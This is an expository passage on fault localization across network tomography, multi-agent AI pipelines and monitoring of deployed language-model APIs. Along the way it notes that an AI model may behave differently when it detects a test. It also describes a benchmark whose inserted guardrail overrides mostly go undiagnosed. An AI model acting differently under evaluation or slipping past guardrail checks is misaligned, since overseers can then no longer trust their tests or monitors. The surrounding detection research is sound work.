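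Ordinary traffic alone was less informative. In a regular network, the links from one switch up to the next layer carry random shares of the same flows, so a fault in any of them has the same effect on the data. With only ordinary traffic, Flock found more than 75% of the faulty links in a nearly regular network, but only slightly more than 40% of the links it reported were faulty. This still narrowed each fault to two or three candidates. Removing some links from the network made the diagnosis more accurate because the remaining ones no longer played identical roles.

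Each method also has settings to tune, and an operator cannot tune them for a fault nobody has seen. When Harsh and colleagues tuned the methods under one set of conditions and tested them under another, Flock's average score with all three kinds of data fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while NetBouncer's average score with recorded routes fell from 0.90 to 0.59.

Roy and colleagues looked for faulty links in a Facebook data centre by monitoring ordinary traffic instead of sending probes. A switch marked each packet to show its route. Each server then grouped its connections by link and tested whether those on one link resent more packets than the rest. A central program combined the servers' results. To simulate loss on a particular link, the researchers made 86 servers discard some incoming packets. The system reliably detected a 0.25% loss within 20 seconds and a 0.15% loss within 40, but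 lower rates took more than a minute to detect or went undetected.

The method compares links with one another, so it found nothing when every link had the same fault, though it still worked when three-quarters of them did. It can also find selective failures if the operator thinks to group the traffic by the right attribute and the affected users send enough packets for the difference to stand out. For example, when one server lost 0.5% of the packets from a single distant rack, grouping by rack revealed the fault.

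A two-week trial on 30 servers found no naturally occurring partial faults. This is little evidence about how well the method works, because such faults are rare. Another large operator told the researchers to expect about ten a day among roughly a million servers.

### Shifting the blame to a healthy link

A compromised router can drop or delay packets selectively. It might handle probes better than users' traffic, much as an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. It can also disrupt selected probes so that the analyst blames another component, which Zhao, Lu and Wang call scapegoating in *Measurement Integrity Attacks against Network Tomography*.

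In their example, links 1 to 4 connect monitors M1 to M4 to a central router. The operator sends four probes, from M1 to each of the other monitors and from M2 to M4. The measurement matrix has full rank, so these probes would normally determine all four delays. Suppose every link has almost no delay, but M1 is malicious and adds 1,000 milliseconds to the probe to M3. The operator's equations are then

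$$x_1 + x_2 = 0, \quad x_1 + x_3 = 1000, \quad x_1 + x_4 = 0, \quad x_2 + x_4 = 0.$$

The only solution gives link 3 a delay of 1,000 milliseconds and the other links none. This solution is wrong because the equations assume that link 1 delays every probe equally.

Checking whether the estimated delays reproduce the measurements can reveal manipulation, but here the check always passes, because four independent equations in four unknowns always have a solution. A fifth probe, from M2 to M3, would reveal a mismatch, because the estimates predict a delay of 1,000 milliseconds but the probe avoids M1 and arrives almost at once.

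Zhao and colleagues prove that no such check can detect the attack if the measurement matrix is square and invertible, or if every measured path through the scapegoat also passes through an attacker. In the second case, the attackers can add to each probe exactly the delay that a slow scapegoat would have caused, so the two situations are observationally equivalent. Repeating the probes or adding more through the same attackers will not help. The operator needs a probe that crosses the suspect link and avoids the attackers, just as the sufficient condition for $k$-identifiability requires a probe that avoids the failed components. Real measurements also never fit perfectly, so the operator has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attack that stays within that tolerance goes undetected.

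A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not who is responsible. To find out, Zhao and colleagues look for paths that share only one link. Suppose M1 now delays its probes to both M3 and M4 by 1,000 milliseconds, and the operator makes the central router a monitor too. A direct measurement shows almost no delay on link 4. Subtracting that from the total for M1 to M4 gives link 1 a delay of 1,000 milliseconds, but the probe from M1 to M2 shows almost no delay on link 1. The delay on link 1 must therefore depend on the probe. Timing link 1 directly would not have revealed this, because M1 doesn't delay that probe. The method needs at least three suitable paths, and monitors at the nodes where the shared link meets the other links.

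*Stealthy DGoS Attack* (Chiu and He, 2021) calculates how much harm an attacker can do without giving the operator proof of which links are responsible. The attacker chooses which links to compromise and how long to delay each path, but all the measurements must be consistent with some set of link delays in which the compromised links look normal.

Compromising more links can weaken an attack, because the attacker needs healthy links to blame. In one small network, measurements along the paths could determine every link's delay if nobody interfered. An attacker who controlled every link could add a total of 2,240 milliseconds of delay across the paths, while one who controlled fewer links could add 15,190 milliseconds.

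On six real network maps, the best attacks added less delay when the measurement matrix had a higher rank relative to the number of links. As this ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average delay added per path fell from about 3 seconds to 0.3. Adding monitors and independent probes therefore limits the damage even when it cannot rule out an attack. These figures may overstate how well the attacks hide, because the attacks only guarantee that one innocent explanation of the measurements exists. When the rank is too low for a unique solution, the operator's software might return another explanation that exposes some of the compromised links.

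### Probes that attackers cannot predict

If attackers know the probes' routes and headers, they can avoid tampering with those packets. Ke and colleagues therefore choose both at random in one version of their system, SDNProbe. Each round then has a chance of catching a fault that affects only some packets or occurs only some of the time, and the chance of missing it shrinks with more rounds. SDNProbe runs on networks in which a central controller programs the switches, so a probe can start and end at any switch. In tests with half of all switches faulty, the randomized version found every faulty switch within 33 seconds, while earlier methods missed between 15% and 40%.

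Random headers work poorly against very narrow faults. If a switch mishandles one address out of 65,536 and each probe picks an address at random, the operator needs about 45,000 probes for an even chance of hitting it, though a user at that address would notice the fault immediately. Random headers also fail if the attacker can recognize probes by something else, such as their size or timing.

Secrecy gives less protection against scapegoating. The attacker that Chiu and He describe does not need to know which paths the operator measures, because it can plan for every path the operator might use. An attack that is consistent with all of those measurements is also consistent with any subset of them. When the operator measured only a random half of the paths, the attack still caused substantial delay on that half, though less than it could have if the attacker had known which paths were measured.

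When the operator measures users' traffic, an attacker gains nothing by recognizing probes, because slowing users down also affects the measurements. However, Chiu and He's attack works on such measurements and can still shift the blame: the operator sees that users' paths are slow but attributes the delay to the wrong link.

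## Locating the failing part of a multi-component AI system

Many AI products are pipelines. A retriever looks up documents, a language model writes an answer from them, and another program formats or checks the result. Other products use agents, which are language models that choose their own actions and call tools such as a web browser. When the final answer is wrong, developers need to know which part to fix.

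The components are retrievers, models, tools and agents, and a request's path is the set of components that handle it. The tester must know the correct answer to each request to tell whether the system's answer is right. If every request goes through the same stages in the same order, the stages are like links in series, and the final answers show only how often the whole chain works. Testers can learn more by swapping one version of a stage for another.

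### Three stages with two versions each

An invented example shows how much this helps. A company has two retrievers, two models and two formatters, which it can combine in eight ways. Assume that an answer is correct only if all three stages succeed, and that the stages fail independently. If their success rates are $r_i$, $m_j$ and $f_k$, a combination succeeds with probability $p_{ijk} = r_i m_j f_k$, so

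$$\log p_{ijk} = \log r_i + \log m_j + \log f_k.$$

The eight combinations give eight equations for six unknowns, but their rank is only four. Call the versions A and B, and list them in the order retriever, model, formatter. Suppose AAA succeeds on 72% of requests, BAA on 57.6%, ABA on 54% and AAB on 64.8%. The other four results follow from these. For example,

$$p_{BBA} = \frac{p_{BAA}\,p_{ABA}}{p_{AAA}} = \frac{0.576 \times 0.54}{0.72} = 0.432.$$

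Many sets of success rates fit all eight results exactly. Here are three of them:

| Component | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever A | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Retriever B | 72% | 72% | 80% |
| Model A | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Formatter A | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Formatter B | 90% | 72% | 81% |

In the first set, model A causes most of AAA's failures. In the second, model A never fails, and formatter A causes most of the failures. Multiplying both models' success rates by some factor and dividing both formatters' by the same factor leaves every result unchanged, and the same is true of the retrievers and formatters. This ambiguity also left the two-monitor case one equation short, and it occurs twice here because there are three stages.

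Comparisons between versions are identifiable. Retriever B succeeds 80% as often as retriever A in every set of success rates that fits the results, so the company knows which retriever to keep. The results also limit the absolute rates, because none can exceed 100%. Model B's success rate must lie between 54% and 75%, so it fails on at least a quarter of requests.

To determine the absolute rates, the company has to test a stage alone or know that some part always works. It could replace the retriever with documents that a person has chosen and checked. If model A and formatter A then succeed on 80% of requests, retriever A's success rate must be 0.72/0.8, or 90%. This test gives the success rates of only the retrievers, and a similar test of either other stage would give the rest. A combination that never failed would determine all the rates, because its three parts would have to be perfect.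 A loss-free path does the same for NetBouncer.

### Repaired errors, hidden errors and difficult requests

Stages in a real system do not always fail independently, and a later stage can repair an earlier error. In the first set of success rates, suppose model A can sometimes answer from memory. It is right 80% of the time with good documents and 40% of the time without them, while model B is never right without them. Replacing retriever A with retriever B now lowers the success rate from 76% to 68.8% with model A, and from 54% to 43.2% with model B. The effect of switching retrievers therefore depends on which model follows them.

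The company can detect this problem by testing the extra combinations. The formula predicts 48.9% for BBA, but the measured rate is 43.2%. The company cannot tell the cause from this mismatch, because the same results would appear if retriever B and model B worked badly together and no model could repair anything.

A fault can also hide another fault further along the path. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the path a command takes from a language model to the program that runs it. The command passes through up to five "hops", each of which may alter it. For example, a hop can strip quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. The researchers traced 69 failures to a path where two hops altered commands, and 38 of these failures appeared only after they had repaired the first hop.

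These faults depend on content and are the counterpart of selective failures in networks. Yang and colleagues replayed 47,828 commands from developers' sessions with coding agents. Of the 11,982 they selected for features likely to cause trouble, such as backslashes or very long text, 10.0% changed on the way. Almost any number of tests with short, plain commands would have missed these faults.

If the retriever and the model fail on the same difficult questions, the system's success rate is no longer the product of their separate success rates. In a system of agents, the path a task takes can also depend on failures, because an agent that gets a bad result may retry or hand the work to another agent.

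### Locating arrays

Sometimes two components work well separately but fail together. A locating array is a set of tests designed to find such combinations. Jin and Tsuchiya (2018), in *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing*, credit the idea to Colbourn and McClary. Each test chooses one value for every factor, such as which retriever to use. An interaction of strength $t$ is a choice of values for $t$ of the factors. A test fails if it contains at least one faulty interaction, so this is the pass-or-fail model with interactions in place of components.

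Let $\rho(\mathcal{T})$ be the set of tests that contain at least one interaction from the set $\mathcal{T}$. The tests form a $(d,t)$-locating array if, for any two sets $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$ of $d$ interactions of strength $t$,

$$\rho(\mathcal{T}_1) = \rho(\mathcal{T}_2) \quad \text{only if} \quad \mathcal{T}_1 = \mathcal{T}_2.$$

The three-stage pipeline has twelve possible pairs of versions from different stages. Testing six of the eight combinations, all except AAA and BBB, is enough to locate a single faulty pair, because each pair produces a different pattern of failures. For example, if retriever A fails with model B, ABA and ABB fail. If retriever A fails with model A, AAB is the only one of the six that fails.

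Jin and Tsuchiya give a larger example, a mobile phone with five factors such as its display, camera and email viewer. There are 108 possible phones and 67 pairs of settings, and 15 tests can locate any single faulty pair. But the manufacturer cannot build some of these phones because certain parts don't work together by design. Among the phones it can build, every one with a 2-megapixel camera also has a 16-million-colour display and no email viewer. If phones with this camera fail, no test can show whether the camera conflicts with the display or with the missing viewer.

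Some faults are indistinguishable even without such restrictions. If a factor has two versions and both are faulty, every test fails, and the same happens if both versions of a different two-version factor are faulty. The company with the pipeline couldn't tell two broken retrievers from two broken models. Jin and Tsuchiya therefore define a constrained locating array, which only has to distinguish the faults that some valid test could distinguish. For the phone, five tests can locate one faulty setting, and 28 can locate up to two faults that each involve one or two settings.

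Locating arrays assume that a faulty combination fails every time. A language model may fail on only some attempts, so a tester would have to repeat each test and decide how many failures count as a fault. A single faulty component can also mask a faulty pair that contains it.

### Execution logs as extra monitors

Developers can usually see more than a system's final answers. An execution log records what each agent produced at each step, which in effect puts monitors inside the system. Studies that use logs to locate failures are therefore not purely black-box tests, and they find that localization is still hard even with this extra information.

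*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents, 126 generated by an algorithm and one designed by people. The goal is to find the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and discussing the difficult cases to find these errors, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

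The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It looked for the mistake in each log by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows its accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, designed system | Step, designed system |
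|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps. They did better at the statistical task of identifying the agent with the largest number of decisive errors overall, which all three did correctly for the designed system. Ghita and colleagues found a similar contrast for congested network links.

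Some of these errors occur because the Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, outputs and system descriptions. With the full logs, their best log-reading method found the responsible component 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. With the outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%.

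Even a full log can omit the place where a fault occurred. Yang and colleagues studied 102 failed commands for which two annotators had agreed on the cause. The route the commands travelled had caused 56 of the failures, but a language model that read the logs attributed 97 of the 102 to the model that wrote the command. The logs contained each command and its result, but not the altered version that reached the next hop. The researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what arrived, which is directly equivalent to adding a monitor in network tomography. Their method then correctly attributed 54 of the 56 failures to the route, and wrongly attributed one other failure to it.

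### Comparing repeated runs

Agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so repeated runs supply different paths without anyone having to swap parts. Spectrum-based fault localization, an established method for ordinary software, compares the parts that appear in failed runs with those in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to agents in a system called Famas.

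Famas repeats a failed task 20 times. A language model then converts each log into a list of actions and groups together actions that mean the same thing. The result is a measurement matrix with a row for each run and a column for each action. Suppose an action appears in $n_{cf}$ failed runs and $n_{cs}$ successful ones, and is absent from $n_{uf}$ failed runs. Its basic score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right).$$

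If 10 of 21 runs fail, a web search that appears in nine failed runs and one successful run scores 0.9, while a planning step that appears in all 21 runs scores 0.74. Famas adjusts these scores for actions that repeat within a run and for differences in how often agents act.

On the Who&When benchmark, Famas found the responsible agent in 57.6% of cases and the responsible action in 29.3%. The best earlier log-reading method found the action in 19.7%. The improvement was largest on the designed system, where Famas found 41.4% of the responsible actions and the earlier methods found at most 8.8%. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent repeating the task and processing the logs.

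Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Ge and colleagues replaced theirs with Tarantula, a standard formula in software testing, accuracy for actions fell to 2.2%. Tarantula gives the maximum score to any action that never appears in a successful run, however rarely it appears in failed ones. This can produce many ties, which the evaluation counted as errors.

No formula can separate the effects of two actions that always appear in the same runs. An action may also be common in failed runs because agents take it after something has gone wrong. Repeating the task more times would make that association clearer but wouldn't show whether the action or the error came first, though the order of steps in the logs may help.

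### Faults inserted at known places

Researchers can avoid some disputes about what caused a failure by creating the faults themselves. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built a benchmark called AgentErrata from runs that had succeeded. They inserted one of ten kinds of failure into each run, such as repeating a step without progress or stopping too early. They checked the resulting runs by hand and kept 303 of them.

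The same paper introduces AgentScope, a diagnostic system that first turns a log into a graph. Each node records a step's purpose, reasoning and action, and each link marks a dependency between steps. A language model then checks the graph for each kind of failure separately. One check tests whether a tool call matches the purpose stated in the step before it. AgentScope keeps all the suspected failures until the end, then selects the one that best explains the outcome.

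The table shows how often each method found the exact faulty step in AgentErrata without knowing the correct answer to the task.

| Language model | Whole log at once | One step at a time | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 17.8% | 35.0% |

AgentScope also identified the right kind of failure in about 45% of cases. However, its ten checks correspond to the ten kinds of failure in AgentErrata, an advantage it would not have with unfamiliar faults. On the designed system in Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found 22.4% of the faulty steps, compared with 24.1% for the same model reading one step at a time.

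Bi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the benchmark's method of assigning blame. In one of its logs, the mistake is marked at step 4, where a web agent opened a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. The agent could still have recovered, but at steps 11 and 15 it was repeatedly clicking the same page, and a content filter eventually stopped the run. A developer might reasonably want to fix any of these three problems.

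Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if its job was to catch the error and it failed to do so. Two methods can therefore name different steps even when their accounts of what happened are identical. More measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to define the faulty component.

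Inserted faults may also be easy to recognize for the wrong reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that inserts one error into each run. In 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the logs, found it 58.8% of the time. Small language models trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

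Xu and Gao found a similar problem in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural ones. A simple program that looked only at the words of the current step found 50.3% of the errors overall, the same as GPT-4.1. But the program found 65.7% of the inserted errors and only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on natural ones. Xu and Gao did not audit AgentErrata, so we don't know whether its results have this problem.

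### What a fault-free run adds

Some faults start in the surrounding software rather than in an agent's reasoning. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted ten kinds of these faults into five applications, including a database query writer and a recruitment assistant. They made tools fail or respond 15 seconds late, corrupted data, sent requests to the wrong agent, and overrode guardrails (checks meant to block forbidden requests). Their benchmark has 25 runs for each kind of fault and 25 with no fault.

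Five language models then tried to diagnose each run from its telemetry, a record of every call with its timing, status and content. The strongest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault as its first choice in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component 31% of the time and got both right 22% of the time.

The results varied widely with the kind of fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the right answer among its first three choices for 24 of 25 failed tools, which leave an error message in the record. It did so for only 11 of 25 slow tools, even though the record contained the information it needed, the duration of each call. For bypassed guardrails it succeeded once in 25 attempts, and the models usually reported no fault.

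To test whether a baseline would help, the researchers also gave some models a record of a fault-free run of the same request. They report results for three Qwen models, which became 3.9, 4.9 and 10.7 percentage points more likely to include the right answer in their first three choices. The largest of the three gained 55 points on outputs that were too long and 35 points on slow tools. Both faults are easy to recognize once the normal length or time is known.

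The fault-free run did not help with bypassed guardrails, and the models' results stayed the same or fell by up to five points. A guardrail records a pass both when it correctly approves a harmless request and when an attacker has overridden it. To tell these cases apart, the diagnostic model would need to know the policy and judge whether the request broke it. Results for corrupted outputs fell by 5 to 15 points, because a plausible but wrong answer may differ from the original no more than two correct answers differ from each other.

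This experiment also had an unusually good baseline because the applications all used one locally run model with its random variation turned off, so the faulty and fault-free runs began from the same conditions. If the model's answers had varied, many differences between two runs would have had nothing to do with the fault.

### Rerunning a task from the middle

As the definition of a decisive error suggests, a more direct test is to return to the suspected step, correct it and see whether the task succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about the cause of a failure need this kind of evidence, because one cannot tell from a finished log whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes one such method, which replaces a step with fresh attempts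 by the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes.

Rerunning the system from suspected steps has so far brought only a modest benefit. It raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' diagnostic method at identifying the exact failing step from 30.3% to 33.3%. A successful correction also does not show that the corrected step was the only cause. For instance, if the model could have answered correctly despite bad documents from the retriever, repairing either the retriever or the model would make the task succeed.

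The restored system may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then ran a fixed sequence of actions from five copies of each state. The copies of a given state always behaved identically, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position too made every copy match the original.

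Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, nor would checking the final result, which was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unchanged rerun with the original before testing any correction. If exact replay is impossible, as it may be with a model that another company hosts, the tester can run both the unchanged and corrected versions many times and compare how often each succeeds. That comparison still assumes that the company has not changed the model since the original failure.

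## Noticing that a deployed model has changed

A language model offered to customers depends on other software and hardware. One program sends each request to one of many servers, another schedules the computation, and chips carry it out. Any of these can fail while the model stays the same. The model can also change, either because its weights become corrupted or because the provider substitutes a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the original. In all these cases, the answers usually still look reasonable.

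To detect a change in a deployed model, a tester needs a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own machines, the developer's official service, or the same service a month earlier. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to each request, as was necessary for locating a fault in a pipeline. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the service under test. The tester wants to know whether $P = Q$. This is easier than inferring a hidden state, because the tester can sample both distributions directly. With enough repetitions, the tester will detect any difference on the chosen prompts. But a difference shows only that something has changed, because many faults could produce the same $Q$.

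### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which decides whether two samples are likely to come from the same distribution. Long answers rarely match exactly, so their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If $k(y, y')$ is that count, the distance between the two sources is

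$$\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y'_P) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q, y'_Q) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_Q),$$

where the subscripts show which source each answer comes from. This is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose a prompt calls for "yes" or "no", and the reference says "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two service answers 52%, and one of each 56%. The distance is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$.

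Chance alone produces some distance between two samples. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them into two groups at random, and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the distances from the random splits, the tester concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A test's power is its probability of detecting a real change. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization, from 32 to 16 bits. The test almost always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 about 75% of the time.

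Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (service addresses) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave different answers from the published weights. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. The distance between them is zero, so they are observationally equivalent under this test, although comparing whole answers would easily distinguish them.

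*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. The power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The distance between two honest deployments of the same model could also be large because they used different inference software. A detected difference is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless the reference runs on similar software.

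Much of the difficulty comes from the random choice of each token. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of this randomness by giving the reference the same random seed as the service, so that the tester can compare their outputs token by token. This works only if the tester knows the service's seed.

### Tracking token probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. A tester who can see them may need only a few requests to notice that the probability of "yes" has fallen from 80% to 78%. A tester who can only count answers would need about 6,500 from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the same change.

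Detecting a change takes a few requests because the token probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, depending on what else the server is processing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" ten times to each version and request one token in reply. They average each token's log probability, then use a permutation test to check whether the averages differ between versions.

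They compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models. The alterations included removing weights, adding noise and fine-tuning (further training), sometimes for only one step. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Costs are for hourly testing at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

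| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. The study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the providers did not reply and two declined to give details. Nobody outside those companies can therefore say how many of the suspected changes were real, or whether the model or only the infrastructure had changed.

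A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the tokens' scores differ by $g$, and no others are close, the model chooses the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a small change to the weights raises $g$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is nearly impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If $g$ had been 1 to begin with, the model would have chosen the first token every time both before and after the change.

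Near-ties are easy to find. The researchers sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

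### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a run of faults in August and September 2025 that shows how long such changes can go unnoticed. It described three of them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
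- On 25 August a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to corrupt the choice of tokens. Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.
- A bug in the compiler for the same chips disrupted the step that shortlists the most probable tokens. According to InfoQ (2025), it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

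A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many people. During the routing fault, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Each fault made the others harder to notice. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had reversed a software update that degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). But the routing fault was still growing and reached its worst hour the day after that announcement. Because the symptoms differed between models and platforms, users' reports did not point to any one cause. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that engineers had found the root causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

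Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a statement that Willison quotes. A test of final answers counts such a recovery as a success, just as a later stage of a pipeline can hide an earlier error. The company's privacy practices also made users' reports harder to investigate.

Would an outside comparison with a reference have done better? If a share $\varepsilon$ of requests reaches faulty servers whose answers follow a distribution $F$, the service as a whole follows

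$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon F.$$

The difference between $Q$ and $P$ is then $\varepsilon(F - P)$. Model equality testing uses a squared distance, so the distance is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. With 16% of requests affected, about 1/39 of the full distance remains, and with 0.8%, only 1/15,625. The number of requests needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so an outside test might have caught the fault at its peak but almost certainly not in early August. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so a tester who sent every probe in one conversation might have reached only healthy servers.

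A fault is much easier to detect when it produces output that a working model almost never does. If a fault puts a Thai character into one English answer in a thousand, checking 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Locating the fault depended on inside knowledge. A stray Thai character suggests a problem with choosing tokens, but doesn't show whether the model, the compiler or a server setting caused it. Engineers could compare what each group of servers was running and reverse a change to see whether the symptom stopped.

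### When the model and its interface are both healthy

A second series of complaints, in March and April 2026, had causes that no test through the model's programming interface could have detected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the products built on top of the model, none of which affected that interface. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The third told Claude to keep its answers short, which made its coding worse.

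At first, the company's own tests did not reproduce the complaints either. The memory bug appeared only after a long break, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions on staff machines. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week.

To investigate the prompt change, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect. They used a broader set of evaluations than they had before release, and one showed a 3% drop. This is like swapping one stage of a pipeline while keeping the rest fixed, and only someone who can edit the instructions can do it. Hidden instructions can also change without the company's approval. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue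 employees and one on a bad update.

### Naming what has changed

An outside tester can sometimes identify the cause of a change, as well as detect it, by keeping a reference for every suspected cause. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, apply this idea to companies called relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The tester uses five prompts that each require a choice from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. The tester collects 50 answers to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored answers from the official service. These 250 requests cost less than five cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of four advertised models, with 15 possible substitutes.

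If the relay fails the test, the method searches stored answers from other models to find the model that best explains the results. It can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, but several explanations may fit. Suppose a prompt has two options, and the advertised model picks the first 60% of the time, model A 20% and model B 40%. If the relay picks it 50% of the time, it could be sending a quarter of its requests to A or half to B. Testing other prompts will usually show which explanation is right.

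However, the method can only name models on its list, so if the real substitute is missing, it may name the closest match. Miao and colleagues also point out that the initial test cannot distinguish a substituted model from a changed system prompt, an added search tool or some other change around the model.

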